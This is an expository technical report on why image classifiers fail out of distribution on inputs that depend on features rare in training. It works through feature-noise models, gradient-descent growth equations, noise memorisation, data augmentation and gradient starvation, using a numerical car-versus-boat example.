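# Out-of-distribution failure caused by features that were rare in training

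## What does it mean for a test input to depend on a rare feature?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a picture. Developers collect labelled examples, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. They then test the model on new examples from the same source. Statisticians treat that source as a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs, and call new examples from it in-distribution data. In use, a model often receives a different mix of inputs. Test data with a different mix are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a model with near-perfect in-distribution accuracy can perform badly on them.

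A model can fail out of distribution because some of the visual cues in the test inputs were rare in training. This cause is easy to overlook because nothing in the test data is new. The labelling rule is the same as in training, and every cue also occurred there and pointed to the right label.

A model that learns to tell cars from boats might train on photographs taken almost entirely from the side, with about one in a thousand taken from above. In side views, it can recognise a car by its wheels and a boat by its hull at the waterline. Neither is visible from above, so the model has to use the outline of the roof and windscreen, or of the deck and bow. In the theory of these failures, a feature is a fixed pattern that appears in some part of the input and indicates the label. The patterns visible from the side are major features, which appear in a large share of training inputs, while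 those visible from above are minor features, which predict the label just as well but appear in only a small share. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives a similar example: if most cows in the training images face right, a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and merely memorise the images of left-facing ones.

A test input depends on a rare feature when it has that feature and no other feature that predicts the label. A drone picture taken at a slant, with the wheels still in view, does not depend on the view from above, because a model that has learned to recognize only wheels will classify it correctly. The failure requires both a feature that was rare in the training set and a test input that depends on it, and it becomes large when the test set has many such inputs.

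### The feature-noise model

Photographs are too complicated for proofs. Theorists replace them with an artificial data distribution, the feature-noise model, in which some pieces of each input hold evidence about the label and the others hold noise. An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_P)$ consists of $P$ patches, as an image consists of tiles, and each patch is a vector of $d$ numbers. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Shen and colleagues use, four steps produce an input:

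1. The label $y$ takes the value $+1$ (car) or $-1$ (boat) with equal probability.
2. A random draw picks one feature from a fixed list of vectors: the major feature $v_0$, or one of $K$ minor features $v_1, \dots, v_K$, each of which has probability $\rho$.
3. One patch holds the chosen feature multiplied by the label, $y v_k$.
4. A second patch holds a noise vector $\xi$, whose $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/d$. Any remaining patches hold weak background noise or nothing.

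The variances in step 4 add up to $\sigma^2$, so the noise vector has length close to $\sigma$. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, study the simplest case, with two patches and a single feature. They instead write $\sigma_p$ for the standard deviation of one noise coordinate, so the noise length is about $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$. They call the ratio of feature length to noise length the signal-to-noise ratio.

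Multiplying by $y$ makes a boat the exact negative of a car, which looks odd. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, avoid this by giving each label its own feature vectors. The choice matters little for two classes because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a pair of separate vectors is equivalent under their learning algorithm to plus and minus their difference. But it does change how many examples count towards each feature. With $y v_k$, cars and boats seen from above count towards the same feature, while with separate vectors, each vector gets about half of those examples.

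Every feature has length 1, and any two features are at right angles. The networks in these papers respond to a patch through its inner product with their weights, so weights that point along $v_0$ produce no response to $v_1$. The feature-noise model therefore rules out any carryover from learning one feature to recognizing another, which is a strong assumption. In real photographs, the side and the top of a car share paint and glass, so some of what a network learns from one view should carry over to the other.

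Two very different sets of weights can fit the training set. Take the simplest possible classifier, which has one weight vector $w$ and adds up the inner products $w \cdot x_p$ over the patches; a positive total means "car". One solution is

$$w_{\text{feature}} = \sum_k v_k ,$$

which gives every input, old or new, a score close to its label $y$. The other is

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \xi_i ,$$

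the sum of the training set's own noise vectors, each with the sign of its label. On training example $j$ the term $y_j \xi_j$ meets the patch $\xi_j$ and contributes about $y_j\sigma^2$, which has the right sign. A fresh input has fresh noise, almost at right angles to everything in the sum, and its score has nothing to do with its label. Fitting an example in this second way, through the random part peculiar to it, is noise memorisation. Shen and colleagues use the same pair of solutions to show that the network's capacity is not the obstacle. It can represent the good solution as easily as the bad one.

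Memorisation works this cleanly only if the noise vectors of different examples barely overlap, which requires a very large $d$. Shen and colleagues assume $d$ far above $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, though they believe $d$ far above $n$ would be enough. By comparison, a 4-by-4 tile of a colour image has 48 numbers. In the slides of a talk on *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Yun describes high dimension as both the key to the proofs and the main limitation of this kind of data. Oh and Yun also ran a simulation with 300 examples and patches of 2,000 numbers, well outside their own technical assumptions. Plain training (minimising the average training loss by gradient descent, with no augmentation or extra data) still learned only the common features, which gives some reassurance that the result can hold when those assumptions aren't met.

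### Multi-view and single-view inputs

The feature-noise model comes from earlier work on a different question. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) wanted to explain why averaging several networks gives better accuracy than any one of them, even when all have the same design and training data. They started by observing that a car can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows alone. Most photographs show all three, but a car that faces the camera may show no wheels.

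Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. In 80% of a class's inputs, called multi-view, both of its features appear at full weight. The other 20% are single-view, half with only the first feature and half with only the second. Every input also contains a trace, with weight 0.1, of a feature from the other class. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify all the multi-view inputs and half the single-view ones, 90% in total. It then memorises the remaining 10% of the training inputs through their noise, so training accuracy reaches 100% while test accuracy stays at 90%. In the corresponding theorem, which covers many classes, a fraction $\mu$ of inputs are single-view, and a single network fits all its training data but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$.

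Both features are common in this setting. Each appears at full weight in 90% of its class, and few inputs have one without the other. The network can therefore fail to learn a very common feature, because the other feature already accounts for nearly all the examples. Which one it misses depends on its random starting weights. In the later, simpler feature-noise models, every input has exactly one label-predicting feature, so every input is in effect single-view, and some features are rarer than others. If plain training misses a feature in these models, the missed feature is predictably a rare one, because of how fast gradient descent learns features relative to noise.

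There is some evidence that real images have this structure. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents heatmaps of the regions that drive a standard image network's output. On different car photographs, the maps highlight a wheel, a rear-view mirror, a front light or a door. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the highlighted parts of aeroplanes include the nose and the tail. Allen-Zhu and Li used the channels of an intermediate layer of a trained network as input for new networks, then removed most of the channels. In one wide network, an eighth of the channels still gave 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, against 81.2% with all of them. So the evidence for a label is often redundant. These results don't show that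 the separate cues are at right angles, or how often a cue occurs alone, and the proofs depend on both properties.

### Two meanings of "minor"

Papers on this topic use "minor feature" and similar terms in two senses. In the first, the feature occurs in few inputs. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) sorts training examples into common-feature data and rare-feature data. Oh and Yun distinguish common, rare and extremely rare features, and give a cat's face and tail as an example of cues that may differ in frequency. When a rare feature occurs, it has its full length.

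In the second sense, the feature is faint within an input. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, adopt the weight-0.1 traces from the multi-view model and call them minor features. Their example is a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. Such a trace could be present in every car photograph, and it points to the wrong class. "Out-of-distribution" also has a different meaning in their paper, where it refers to outliers that belong to none of the known classes and the aim is to detect them. A drone photograph of a car, by contrast, belongs to a known class, and the model should label it as a car. In this report, "minor" always has the first sense, rare across inputs and at full strength where present.

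Faint traces also appear in the rare-feature papers as a nuisance, and they affect what a model does when it has learned nothing useful about an input. Oh and Yun add to the noise patch a weak copy of a common feature, with either label equally likely, so a network that has learned only common features predicts at chance. In the model of Shen and colleagues, the trace always points to the wrong class, so a network that hasn't learned the minor feature could do worse than chance.

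### A running example

A numerical example shows the size of the effect. It has one major and one minor feature, no faint traces, and two patches per input. Following Cao and colleagues and Oh and Yun, we assume the noise is exactly at right angles to the features.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training examples, $n$ | 10,000 |
| Number of minor features, $K$ | 1 |
| Share of examples with the minor feature, $\rho$ | 0.1% |
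| Minor-feature count, $n\rho$ | 10 |
| Length of each feature | 1 |
| Length of the noise, $\sigma$ | 4 |
| In-distribution test data | 99.9% major feature only, 0.1% minor feature only |
| OOD test data | 10% major feature only, 90% minor feature only |

The minor-feature count $n\rho$ is the expected number of distinct training examples that carry the feature. When it is 10, the actual number typically varies between 7 and 13 across training sets. A training set almost certainly contains the feature, since the chance of having no such examples is about 1 in 22,000. Whether ten examples are enough to learn the feature depends on the noise length, among other things.

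Suppose that they are not enough, and that training ends with the weights

$$w = v_0 + \sum_{i \in M} y_i \xi_i ,$$

where $M$ is the set of ten or so training examples that carry the minor feature. Shen and colleagues arrive at a mixture of this form, with the frequent features learned and the remaining examples memorised. Let each patch have a million numbers. A training example with the major feature then gets a score of about $y$. A memorised example gets about $16y$, because the noise has squared length 16. Training accuracy is 100%. A fresh input with only the minor feature gets a score that is typically around 0.05 in size, and its sign is equally likely to be right or wrong.

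If a share $q$ of the test inputs depends on the unlearned feature, and the model is right on everything else, its error is $q/2$. For in-distribution data, $q$ is 0.1%, so the error is 0.05%. For the OOD test set, $q$ is 90%, so the error is 45%, which is 900 times as high. An ordinary held-out test set would hardly reveal this problem. Among 10,000 in-distribution test inputs, about ten depend on the feature and the model gets about five of them wrong, few enough to be mistaken for mislabelled pictures.

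The in-distribution figure agrees with a formula that Oh and Yun prove for plain training, under which test accuracy is 1 minus half the total share of the rare features. Their theorem does not cover the running example, because it assumes that the count of every feature is far larger than $\sqrt{n}\log d$, and $\sqrt{n}$ alone is 100 for $n = 10{,}000$. The arithmetic above assumes only that the model guesses on the minor feature. Showing that training produces such a model requires a separate argument.

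The OOD test set changes how often each feature occurs but not its link to the label. Shen and colleagues refer to the same kind of change when they remark that a network that learns all the features is robust to shifts in their proportions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) instead uses a linear model and forces chosen features into every test input, keeping the labelling rule and the usual rates of all other features. One of its test distributions requires two rare features to appear together, a combination that was very likely absent from training. These inputs can contain several informative features at once, so a test input need not depend on any one of them in the sense used here.

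### Three failures that look similar

In the running example the model fails because it hasn't learned a real feature, whereas with a spurious feature it fails because it has learned a link to the label that doesn't hold for the test input. Suppose that in the training photographs nearly all boats have blue water around them and cars do not, so the model learns to treat blue surroundings as a sign of a boat. It will then mislabel a boat on a trailer or a car on the deck of a ferry. Shen and colleagues sketch a version of this in the patch model, where a spurious vector $u$ appears in both classes but more often in one, and the network learns it because of that difference in frequency. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives each input one patch for a feature whose link to the label is stable and another for a spurious feature. Accuracy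 on the affected inputs can help distinguish the two cases, since a missing feature leaves it at about 50%, at least when there are no misleading traces, while a spurious feature whose link to the label has reversed can push it well below chance.

A feature that is absent from training poses a different problem from a rare one. If no training photograph shows the underside of a vehicle, then $\rho = 0$ for that view, and the model has no information about it to use on an overturned car. No change to the training procedure can extract a direction that the data do not contain. If ten photographs show the underside, the data contain the information, but training may not use it.

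The third case is a rare class. If only ten of the 10,000 training photographs show boats, all from the side, a model that always answers "car" is 99.9% accurate overall, but measuring accuracy separately for each class shows that it gets every boat wrong. The same check would not reveal a problem in the running example, because the minor feature is split evenly between cars and boats and accuracy is 99.95% on each.

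Surveys of distribution shift make similar distinctions but use somewhat different categories. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines three types of shift using coloured shapes, where the task is to name the shape. Spurious correlation means that colour and shape go together only in training. Low-data drift means that a colour such as red is scarce in training but common in the test set. Unseen data shift means that red is missing from training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same three types. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has four, calling the scarce-colour case "attribute imbalance" and adding class imbalance.

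Low-data drift, or attribute imbalance, is the closest match to the failure on minor features, but not an exact one. In those schemes, colour by itself carries no information about shape, so a model that ignores colour will name a red square correctly however few it had in training. Yang and colleagues build this into their framework by giving each input a core that identifies the label and stays the same across attributes. The drone photographs differ because, in the feature-noise model, the two views of a car have no common core, even if the camera angle is called an attribute. The evidence for "car" is a different vector when the car is seen from above, so ignoring the camera angle does not help.

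Real datasets usually combine several kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land birds and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds, as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Its smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model could score poorly on that group because of the misleading background, the shortage of examples, or both.

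## Why does training learn common features and neglect rare ones?

The running example assumed that training would memorise the ten photographs taken from above instead of learning the feature they share. In a suitable network, gradient descent does this because it learns the noise in those photographs faster than the shared feature. The weights start small and grow towards the features and towards each example's noise at different rates. Once either one fits an example, that example has much less effect on the rest of training.

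### One step of gradient descent

Shen and colleagues analyse a small convolutional network. It has $C$ neurons, and neuron $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ with as many numbers as a patch. The neuron takes the inner product of its weights with every patch in turn and passes each result through a curved function $\psi$. The second layer adds everything up:

$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \psi(w_c \cdot x_p).$$

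A positive total means "car". In the simplest case, $\psi(z) = z^3/3$ for $z$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $\psi$ continues as a straight line of slope 1 outside that range. The general version replaces $z^3/3$ with $|z|^q/q$, given the sign of $z$, for any constant $q \ge 3$. In the simplest case, the slope $\psi'(z)$ near zero is $z^2$, so a neuron that responds weakly to a patch also learns little from it.

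Training minimises the average of the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yF(x)})$. The slope of this loss determines how strongly example $i$ pulls on the weights:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_i F(x_i)}} .$$

The pull is 1/2 when the output is 0, and the output is close to 0 at the start of training. The pull falls to about 0.007 once the output has the right sign and a size of 5.

With very small steps, the weights $w$ of one neuron change at the rate

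$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \Big[\psi'(w\cdot v_{k_i})\, v_{k_i} + \psi'(w\cdot \xi_i)\, y_i \xi_i\Big].$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps times the step size, $n$ is the number of training examples, $v_{k_i}$ is the feature in example $i$, and $\xi_i$ is its noise. Each example adds a little of its feature and its noise to the weights, both scaled by the same pull $r_i$.

### The growth equations

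The inner product $w \cdot v_k$ measures how well a neuron is aligned with feature $v_k$. To see how it grows, take the inner product of both sides of the last equation with $v_k$. The features are at right angles, so only the examples that carry $v_k$ contribute. They make up a share $\rho_k$ of the training set, and each has a pull of about 1/2 early on. This gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w\cdot v_k) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\rho_k\,\|v_k\|^2\,\psi'(w\cdot v_k),$$

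where $\|v_k\|$ is the length of the feature. For the noise of a single example $j$, the same step gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w\cdot y_j\xi_j) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|\xi_j\|^2}{n}\,\psi'(w\cdot \xi_j).$$

The two equations differ only in the middle factor. All $n\rho_k$ examples with the feature push the weights in the same direction, and averaging over the training set turns that count into $\rho_k$. Only one example contains $\xi_j$, so its factor is $1/n$. The first equation shows that learning speed depends on a feature's magnitude and frequency, as Shen notes in the lecture slides *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*. A rare feature is learned slowly because its frequency is low. The noise $\xi_j$ is even less frequent, but its length compensates for this.

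Both equations ignore the overlaps between noise vectors and between noise and features, which stay small when the patch dimension $d$ is very large.

In the running example, the squared noise length is 16 and the minor-feature count is 10, so the middle factor slightly favors the noise. Neurons also respond more strongly to the noise at the start of training. If each starting weight is a random number with standard deviation $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, a neuron's initial response is around 0.01 to a feature of length 1 and around 0.04 to noise of length 4. Because $\psi'(z) = z^2$, the larger response grows disproportionately faster.

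With $q = 3$, an alignment $a$ obeys $da/dt = \kappa a^2$ for some constant $\kappa$. This means $1/a$ falls at the steady rate $\kappa$, so we can easily calculate how long each alignment would take to reach 1 if the pull stayed at 1/2.

| | Major feature | Noise of one example | Minor feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting alignment | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Growth constant $\kappa$ | 0.4995 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
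| Time to reach 1 | 198 | 30,000 | 198,000 |

The network learns the major feature about 150 times faster than it can memorise any one photograph, so it can fit the side views without memorising them. For the ten photographs from above, memorising is more than six times as fast as learning the feature they share.

In general, learning a feature of length 1 takes time of order $1/(\rho_k\sigma_0^{q-2})$, and memorising an example takes time of order $n/(\sigma^q\sigma_0^{q-2})$, where $\sigma$ is the noise length. Two of the $q$ powers of $\sigma$ come from the squared length in the growth equation, and the other $q-2$ come from the head start. The model therefore memorises an example before it learns the feature when $n\rho_k$ is well below $\sigma^q$.

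### Why the rare feature does not catch up

The figure of 198,000 assumes that the pull of the ten photographs stays constant, but it fades once the network has fitted them through their noise. No other examples carry the minor feature, so more training time alone is not enough for the network to learn it.

Dividing one growth equation by the other gives the size of the effect. The pull cancels, leaving a relation between the two alignments that doesn't depend on how long training takes. If all ten examples behave alike, the minor-feature alignment rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0118 by the time the noise alignment reaches 1, and to 0.0122 by the time the network's output on these examples reaches 5. For the minor-feature alignment to reach 1, the output would have to grow to about 135. Output grows roughly with the logarithm of training time at that stage, so this would take around $10^{61}$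 units of time.

Cao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their single-feature version. They write each neuron's weights as the starting weights plus a multiple of the feature and multiples of the training noise vectors. The feature's multiple and the noise multiples that help fit the labels never shrink, so training never undoes its memorising. In the first stage of the proof, every pull stays roughly constant and the alignments separate in size. In the second, the pulls fade, but the differences in alignment persist. When the noise is strong enough relative to the feature, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the feature's multiple stays near its starting scale.

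Memorisation in the running example depends on the curvature of $\psi$. For the linear classifier used earlier to display the memorising weights, $\psi'$ is constant, so a head start does not speed up growth. Feature and noise would contribute to the output on the ten photographs in the ratio 10 to 16 throughout training. The feature would supply 38% of the output, and the classifier would label fresh photographs from above correctly. Memorising weights like those in the running example therefore come from training a curved network, and gradient descent on the linear classifier itself would not produce them. Shen and colleagues find more generally that nonlinear networks can memorise at noise levels where linear models still learn the feature.

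### The theorem for plain training

Shen and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem. Their inputs are those of the feature-noise model, faint traces included. The main conditions are these:

- One feature is dominant, with a share of the data that does not shrink as the problem grows. Every other feature has $n\rho_k$ far below $\sigma^q$.
- The noise is strong but not overwhelming: $\sigma^q$ is far above 1 and far below $n$.
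- The starting weights are small, with $\sigma_0$ far below $1/\sigma$.
- The dimension is large enough that $nK$ is far below $(\sigma_0\sigma)^{q-1}\sqrt{d}$. Here $K$ counts all the features, the dominant one included.

According to the theorem, when the network first classifies every training example correctly by a clear margin, it has, with high probability, learned none of the minor features. Its test error at that point is at least about half of those features' total share.

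The theorem's conditions are asymptotic and very restrictive at realistic sizes. Shen and colleagues give a set of values that satisfies them, in which each quantity is a power of $d$. For patches of a million numbers, these values give noise of length 4, as in the running example, but only about 95 training examples. Reaching 10,000 examples with the same powers would require patches of about a trillion numbers. So the theorem doesn't cover the running example, and the times in the table come only from the simplified equations.

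The theorem also covers training only until the network fits the training set. Shen and colleagues say that the network might still learn the minor features with longer training, though they expect the gradients to stay small. The proof by Cao and colleagues covers training down to an arbitrarily small loss, but its setting does not mix common and rare features.

### Making the rare view common

If a network fails to learn some features because they are rare, making them more common should fix this. Shen and colleagues' second theorem covers data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. They assume $K-1$ transformations that together turn each feature into each of the others. Adding the transformed copies to the $n$ original examples gives $nK$ examples, in which every feature is equally common. Under the same conditions as before, the network learns every feature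 before it memorises noise, and its test error becomes negligible.

In the running example, a single transformation would swap the side view and the view from above, producing 20,000 examples, half with each feature. The minor feature's share would rise from 0.1% to 50%, and its learning time would fall from 198,000 to 396. Memorising one example would take 60,000 instead of 30,000, because each noise vector would be a smaller part of a larger set. Memorisation slows only if the transformation also changes the noise, since an exact copy would repeat the same noise vector and strengthen it.

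The theorem assumes a transformation that turns common features into rare ones, which isn't always available. A horizontal flip turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one, but no simple operation on pixels turns the side of a car into its roof.

Of the three experiments that accompany the theorems, the one closest to the question used artificial inputs with 15 positions and three numbers at each. One position held the feature and the others held noise, so the "views" were the same feature at different positions. Shen and colleagues first trained a network with two convolutional layers on a balanced set. They then added examples with the feature at one favoured position only, and tested on balanced data. When the noise was not too strong, the added examples left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. With very strong noise they could raise it, because the balanced set alone was too small for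 the network to learn any view.

According to the growth equations, the extra examples do not help because they lower $\rho$ and $1/n$ by the same factor, so learning a rare view and memorising its examples slow down equally. But the equations do not account for the loss of accuracy, so something else must have contributed to it.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test images had no such row. Shifting the row at random by up to two pixels in each pass through the data improved test accuracy, even when the cat rows and dog rows stayed well apart. The rest of the image didn't change, so accuracy probably improved because a moving row is harder to learn. This supports the idea that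 augmentation changes how quickly a model learns some features relative to others, though the row is a spurious feature, not a rare one.

The last experiment compared altered copies with new photographs. The training set always had 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some were independent, and the rest were slightly cropped or flipped copies of those, which stayed the same throughout training. When at least half the images were independent, an altered copy helped nearly as much as a new image. One copy per image is unlikely to teach a network that position doesn't matter in general, so the usual explanation for why augmentation helps probably doesn't account for this result. The result fits the account based on learning speeds, but the experiment didn't test rare and common features separately.

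### Gradient starvation

In the feature-noise model, the network uses noise to fit the examples containing the minor feature before it can learn that feature. A major feature can play the same role if it occurs in the same input. Suppose the ten drone photographs are taken at a slant, so that the wheels and the roof are visible. By time 198, the network has learned wheels from the other 9,990 images, but its alignment with the roof has moved only from 0.01000 to 0.01001. From then on, it increasingly uses wheels to fit the ten photographs too, so they have less and less effect on training, and the network neither memorises them nor learns the roof.

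Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a network with one hidden layer in which both layers learn. Every input in the first class contains a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second feature $x_2$. Neither occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. Training stops when the network gives every first-class input a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of belonging to its class. At that moment, the probability it gives to an input with $x_2$ alone is at most

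$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}} .$$

The proof compares how fast the network's weights on the two features grow. Only a fraction $\lambda$ of the inputs add to the weight on $x_2$. Those inputs also contain $x_1$, so the network fits them at least as well as the others, and each changes the weights no more than the others do. Given suitable initial weights, the weight on $x_2$ therefore stays below $\lambda$ times the weight on $x_1$. If training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence on an input containing only $x_2$ is at most 72% when $x_2$ is present in 10% of the class, 52% when it is present in 1%, and 50.2% when it is present in 0.1%, as in the running example.

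These bounds on confidence all lie above 50%, so in this noiseless setting the network would still label an input with $x_2$ alone correctly, though by a tiny margin. Low confidence leads to errors only when there is some disturbance, such as the noise patch in the feature-noise model. The analysis also makes other strong assumptions, namely that inputs from the same class have positive inner products and that no neuron responds to both classes at the start.

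Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran a test on real images, in which they brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a standard network. It scored 100% on test pictures altered the same way and 43.2% on the original ones. The network had evidently learned to use brightness and had gained no usable knowledge of cats and dogs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since brightness was present in every image while whiskers, for example, were not. But brightness is also a very simple cue that covers the whole picture, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Brightness is also a spurious feature here, because it isn't linked to the label in the original pictures.

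*Gradient Starvation* supplies the more general theory. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) treats very wide networks whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights. It defines features mathematically, as the principal directions of the network's response to the training data, each with a strength $s$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2:

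$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0 ,$$

where $z_2^*$ is that response at the end of training. The main theorem proves this inequality for two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, meaning that they share examples. If each feature belongs to a separate example, the equations come apart and there is no starvation. This agrees with the patch model, where a major feature can't starve a minor one that never appears beside it.

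*Gradient Starvation* shows that a slight change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clouds of points using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several common forms of regularisation did not change this.

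Starvation can also help when training and test data share the dominant feature, because ignoring weaker features keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why neural networks generalise well. But starvation hurts performance when the weaker feature occurs without the dominant one, as it does in 90% of the running example's OOD test set.

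Related effects occur in other kinds of network. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) studies a transformer, the design behind current language models, in which attention layers select information and later layers process it. It proves that the gradient reaching the attention scores is at most a constant times the square root of the loss, as long as the later layers' sensitivity to their input stays bounded. If the later layers memorise the training set first, the loss falls and the attention layers receive little gradient. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in networks that combine several types of data about linked items. When all the types shared one loss, the network soon fitted the data using the dominant type, and the gradient for the weaker visual type collapsed. Giving each type its own loss prevented this collapse.

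Other papers use the term more loosely. In *TIDE* (2026), rare words in a language model's vocabulary receive about a millionth of the gradient signal of common ones because they occur so seldom. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) derives the slow learning of meaning from the shape of the loss, which is steep in directions related to syntax and shallow in those related to meaning. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation, in which progress in one direction does not slow progress in another. Both papers describe a weak signal, whereas in the 2018 account the signal for a feature disappears because another feature has already fitted the example.

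A neglected feature may still be partly present in the network. In a test called MNIST-CIFAR, each input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half is enough to determine the label. Shah and colleagues had found that networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of the trained weights and found that the networks did respond to the photographs. Predictions alone can therefore understate what a network has learned, though the unused features don't help a user who sees only the predictions.

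### Which assumptions carry the proofs

The result depends most on the assumption that features are at right angles. If the two features in the running example had an inner product of 0.1 instead of 0, a neuron that had learned the side view would respond to the view from above with 0.1, ten times its starting value. By the growth equation, it would then need at most 18,000 more units of time to learn the minor feature, less than the 30,000 that memorising takes. So a modest positive overlap, which shared paint and glass might produce, would reverse the outcome. However, the views in the 15-position experiment were the same pattern in different places, and the network still failed to benefit from the extra examples.

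Small starting weights keep every pull near 1/2 while the alignments separate. With large starting weights, a network behaves more like a linear model, and the head start matters less. Starvation does not require small starting weights, since the 2020 theory covers these nearly linear networks. Smaller starting weights are also not always better in practice. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied a multiplier on the network's output, which is equivalent to varying the size of the starting weights. In standard image networks trained to at least 99% training accuracy, an intermediate multiplier worked best. On CIFAR-100, one network reached 59.76% accuracy on in-distribution test data at the best setting and 53.57% at the default. The paper's theory requires any two training inputs of the same class to resemble each other, so it does not cover a class with two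 unrelated views.

Recent work has relaxed assumptions about noise and the network more than those about features. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) lets the noise distribution depend on the class and uses ReLU, the standard activation function. Memorised noise can then hold some information about new examples of the class, so a network that memorises can still do better than guessing. For linear classifiers, *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) allows a wider range of noise distributions, but near-right angles between noise and signal still explain the transition from failure to success.

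*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison of signal and noise to a transformer for images. Its proof has the same first stage, with every pull close to 1/2. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly analyze Mamba, which processes a sequence step by step and uses a gate to select what to keep. They prove that Mamba learns faster when relevant pieces make up a larger share of each input, but this result concerns frequency within an input rather than across the training set.

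Deep networks and overlapping features remain difficult to analyze. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes in a single framework how two-layer networks learn features one after another, partly because earlier analyses had relied on restrictions such as orthogonal inputs or linear activations. Shandirasegaran and colleagues still assume orthogonal features, and their model has a single Mamba layer followed by a two-layer network. To their knowledge, earlier proofs about feature learning also dealt mainly with shallow networks.

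## How many examples of a rare feature are enough?

The growth equations give one learning time for a feature and another for the noise of a single example. The two times are equal at a certain minor-feature count $n\rho$. Above that count, plain training learns the feature before it memorises the examples that carry it. For a feature of length $\|v\|$, noise of length $\sigma$ and an activation that behaves like $|z|^q$ near zero, this happens when

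$$n\rho\left(\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\right)^{q} \gtrsim 1 \qquad (q > 2).$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the formula drops constant factors and logarithms. If the activation is close to linear, the longer noise gains nothing from its head start, and only the squared lengths from the growth equations remain:

$$n\rho\left(\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\right)^{2} \gtrsim 1 .$$

The same exponent applies to the quadratic activation $z^2$, where a head start shortens the learning time only by a logarithmic amount.

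### The count decides

In the running example, the noise is four times as long as the feature, so a near-linear network needs about $4^2 = 16$ examples with the minor feature, and a cubic network needs about $4^3 = 64$. (The learning times tabulated earlier give 66 for the cubic network, because the formula is approximate.) At $\rho = 0.1\%$, this requires a training set of 16,000 or 64,000 photographs. With $n$ fixed at 10,000, the share of photographs taken from above would have to rise from 0.1% (ten photographs) to 0.16% or 0.64%.

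Changing $n$ and $\rho$ separately in the cubic network shows which quantity matters.

| $n$ | $\rho$ | $n\rho$ | Time to learn the minor feature | Time to memorise one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 19,800 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 198,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,980,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,980 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 198,000 | 300,000 |

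Memorising is 6.6 times as fast as learning whenever the count is 10, but learning is 1.5 times as fast as memorising when the count is 100. The outcome therefore depends on both $n$ and $\rho$. A share of 0.1% is too small in a set of 10,000, where it gives 10 examples, but large enough in a set of 100,000, where it gives 100. Adding 90,000 side views to the original 10,000 photographs does not help with the view from above, because the number of photographs taken from above stays the same.

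At $n\rho = 64$, the actual number of photographs taken from above is typically between 56 and 72, so two training sets from the same source could give different results.

### Comparison with the published theorems

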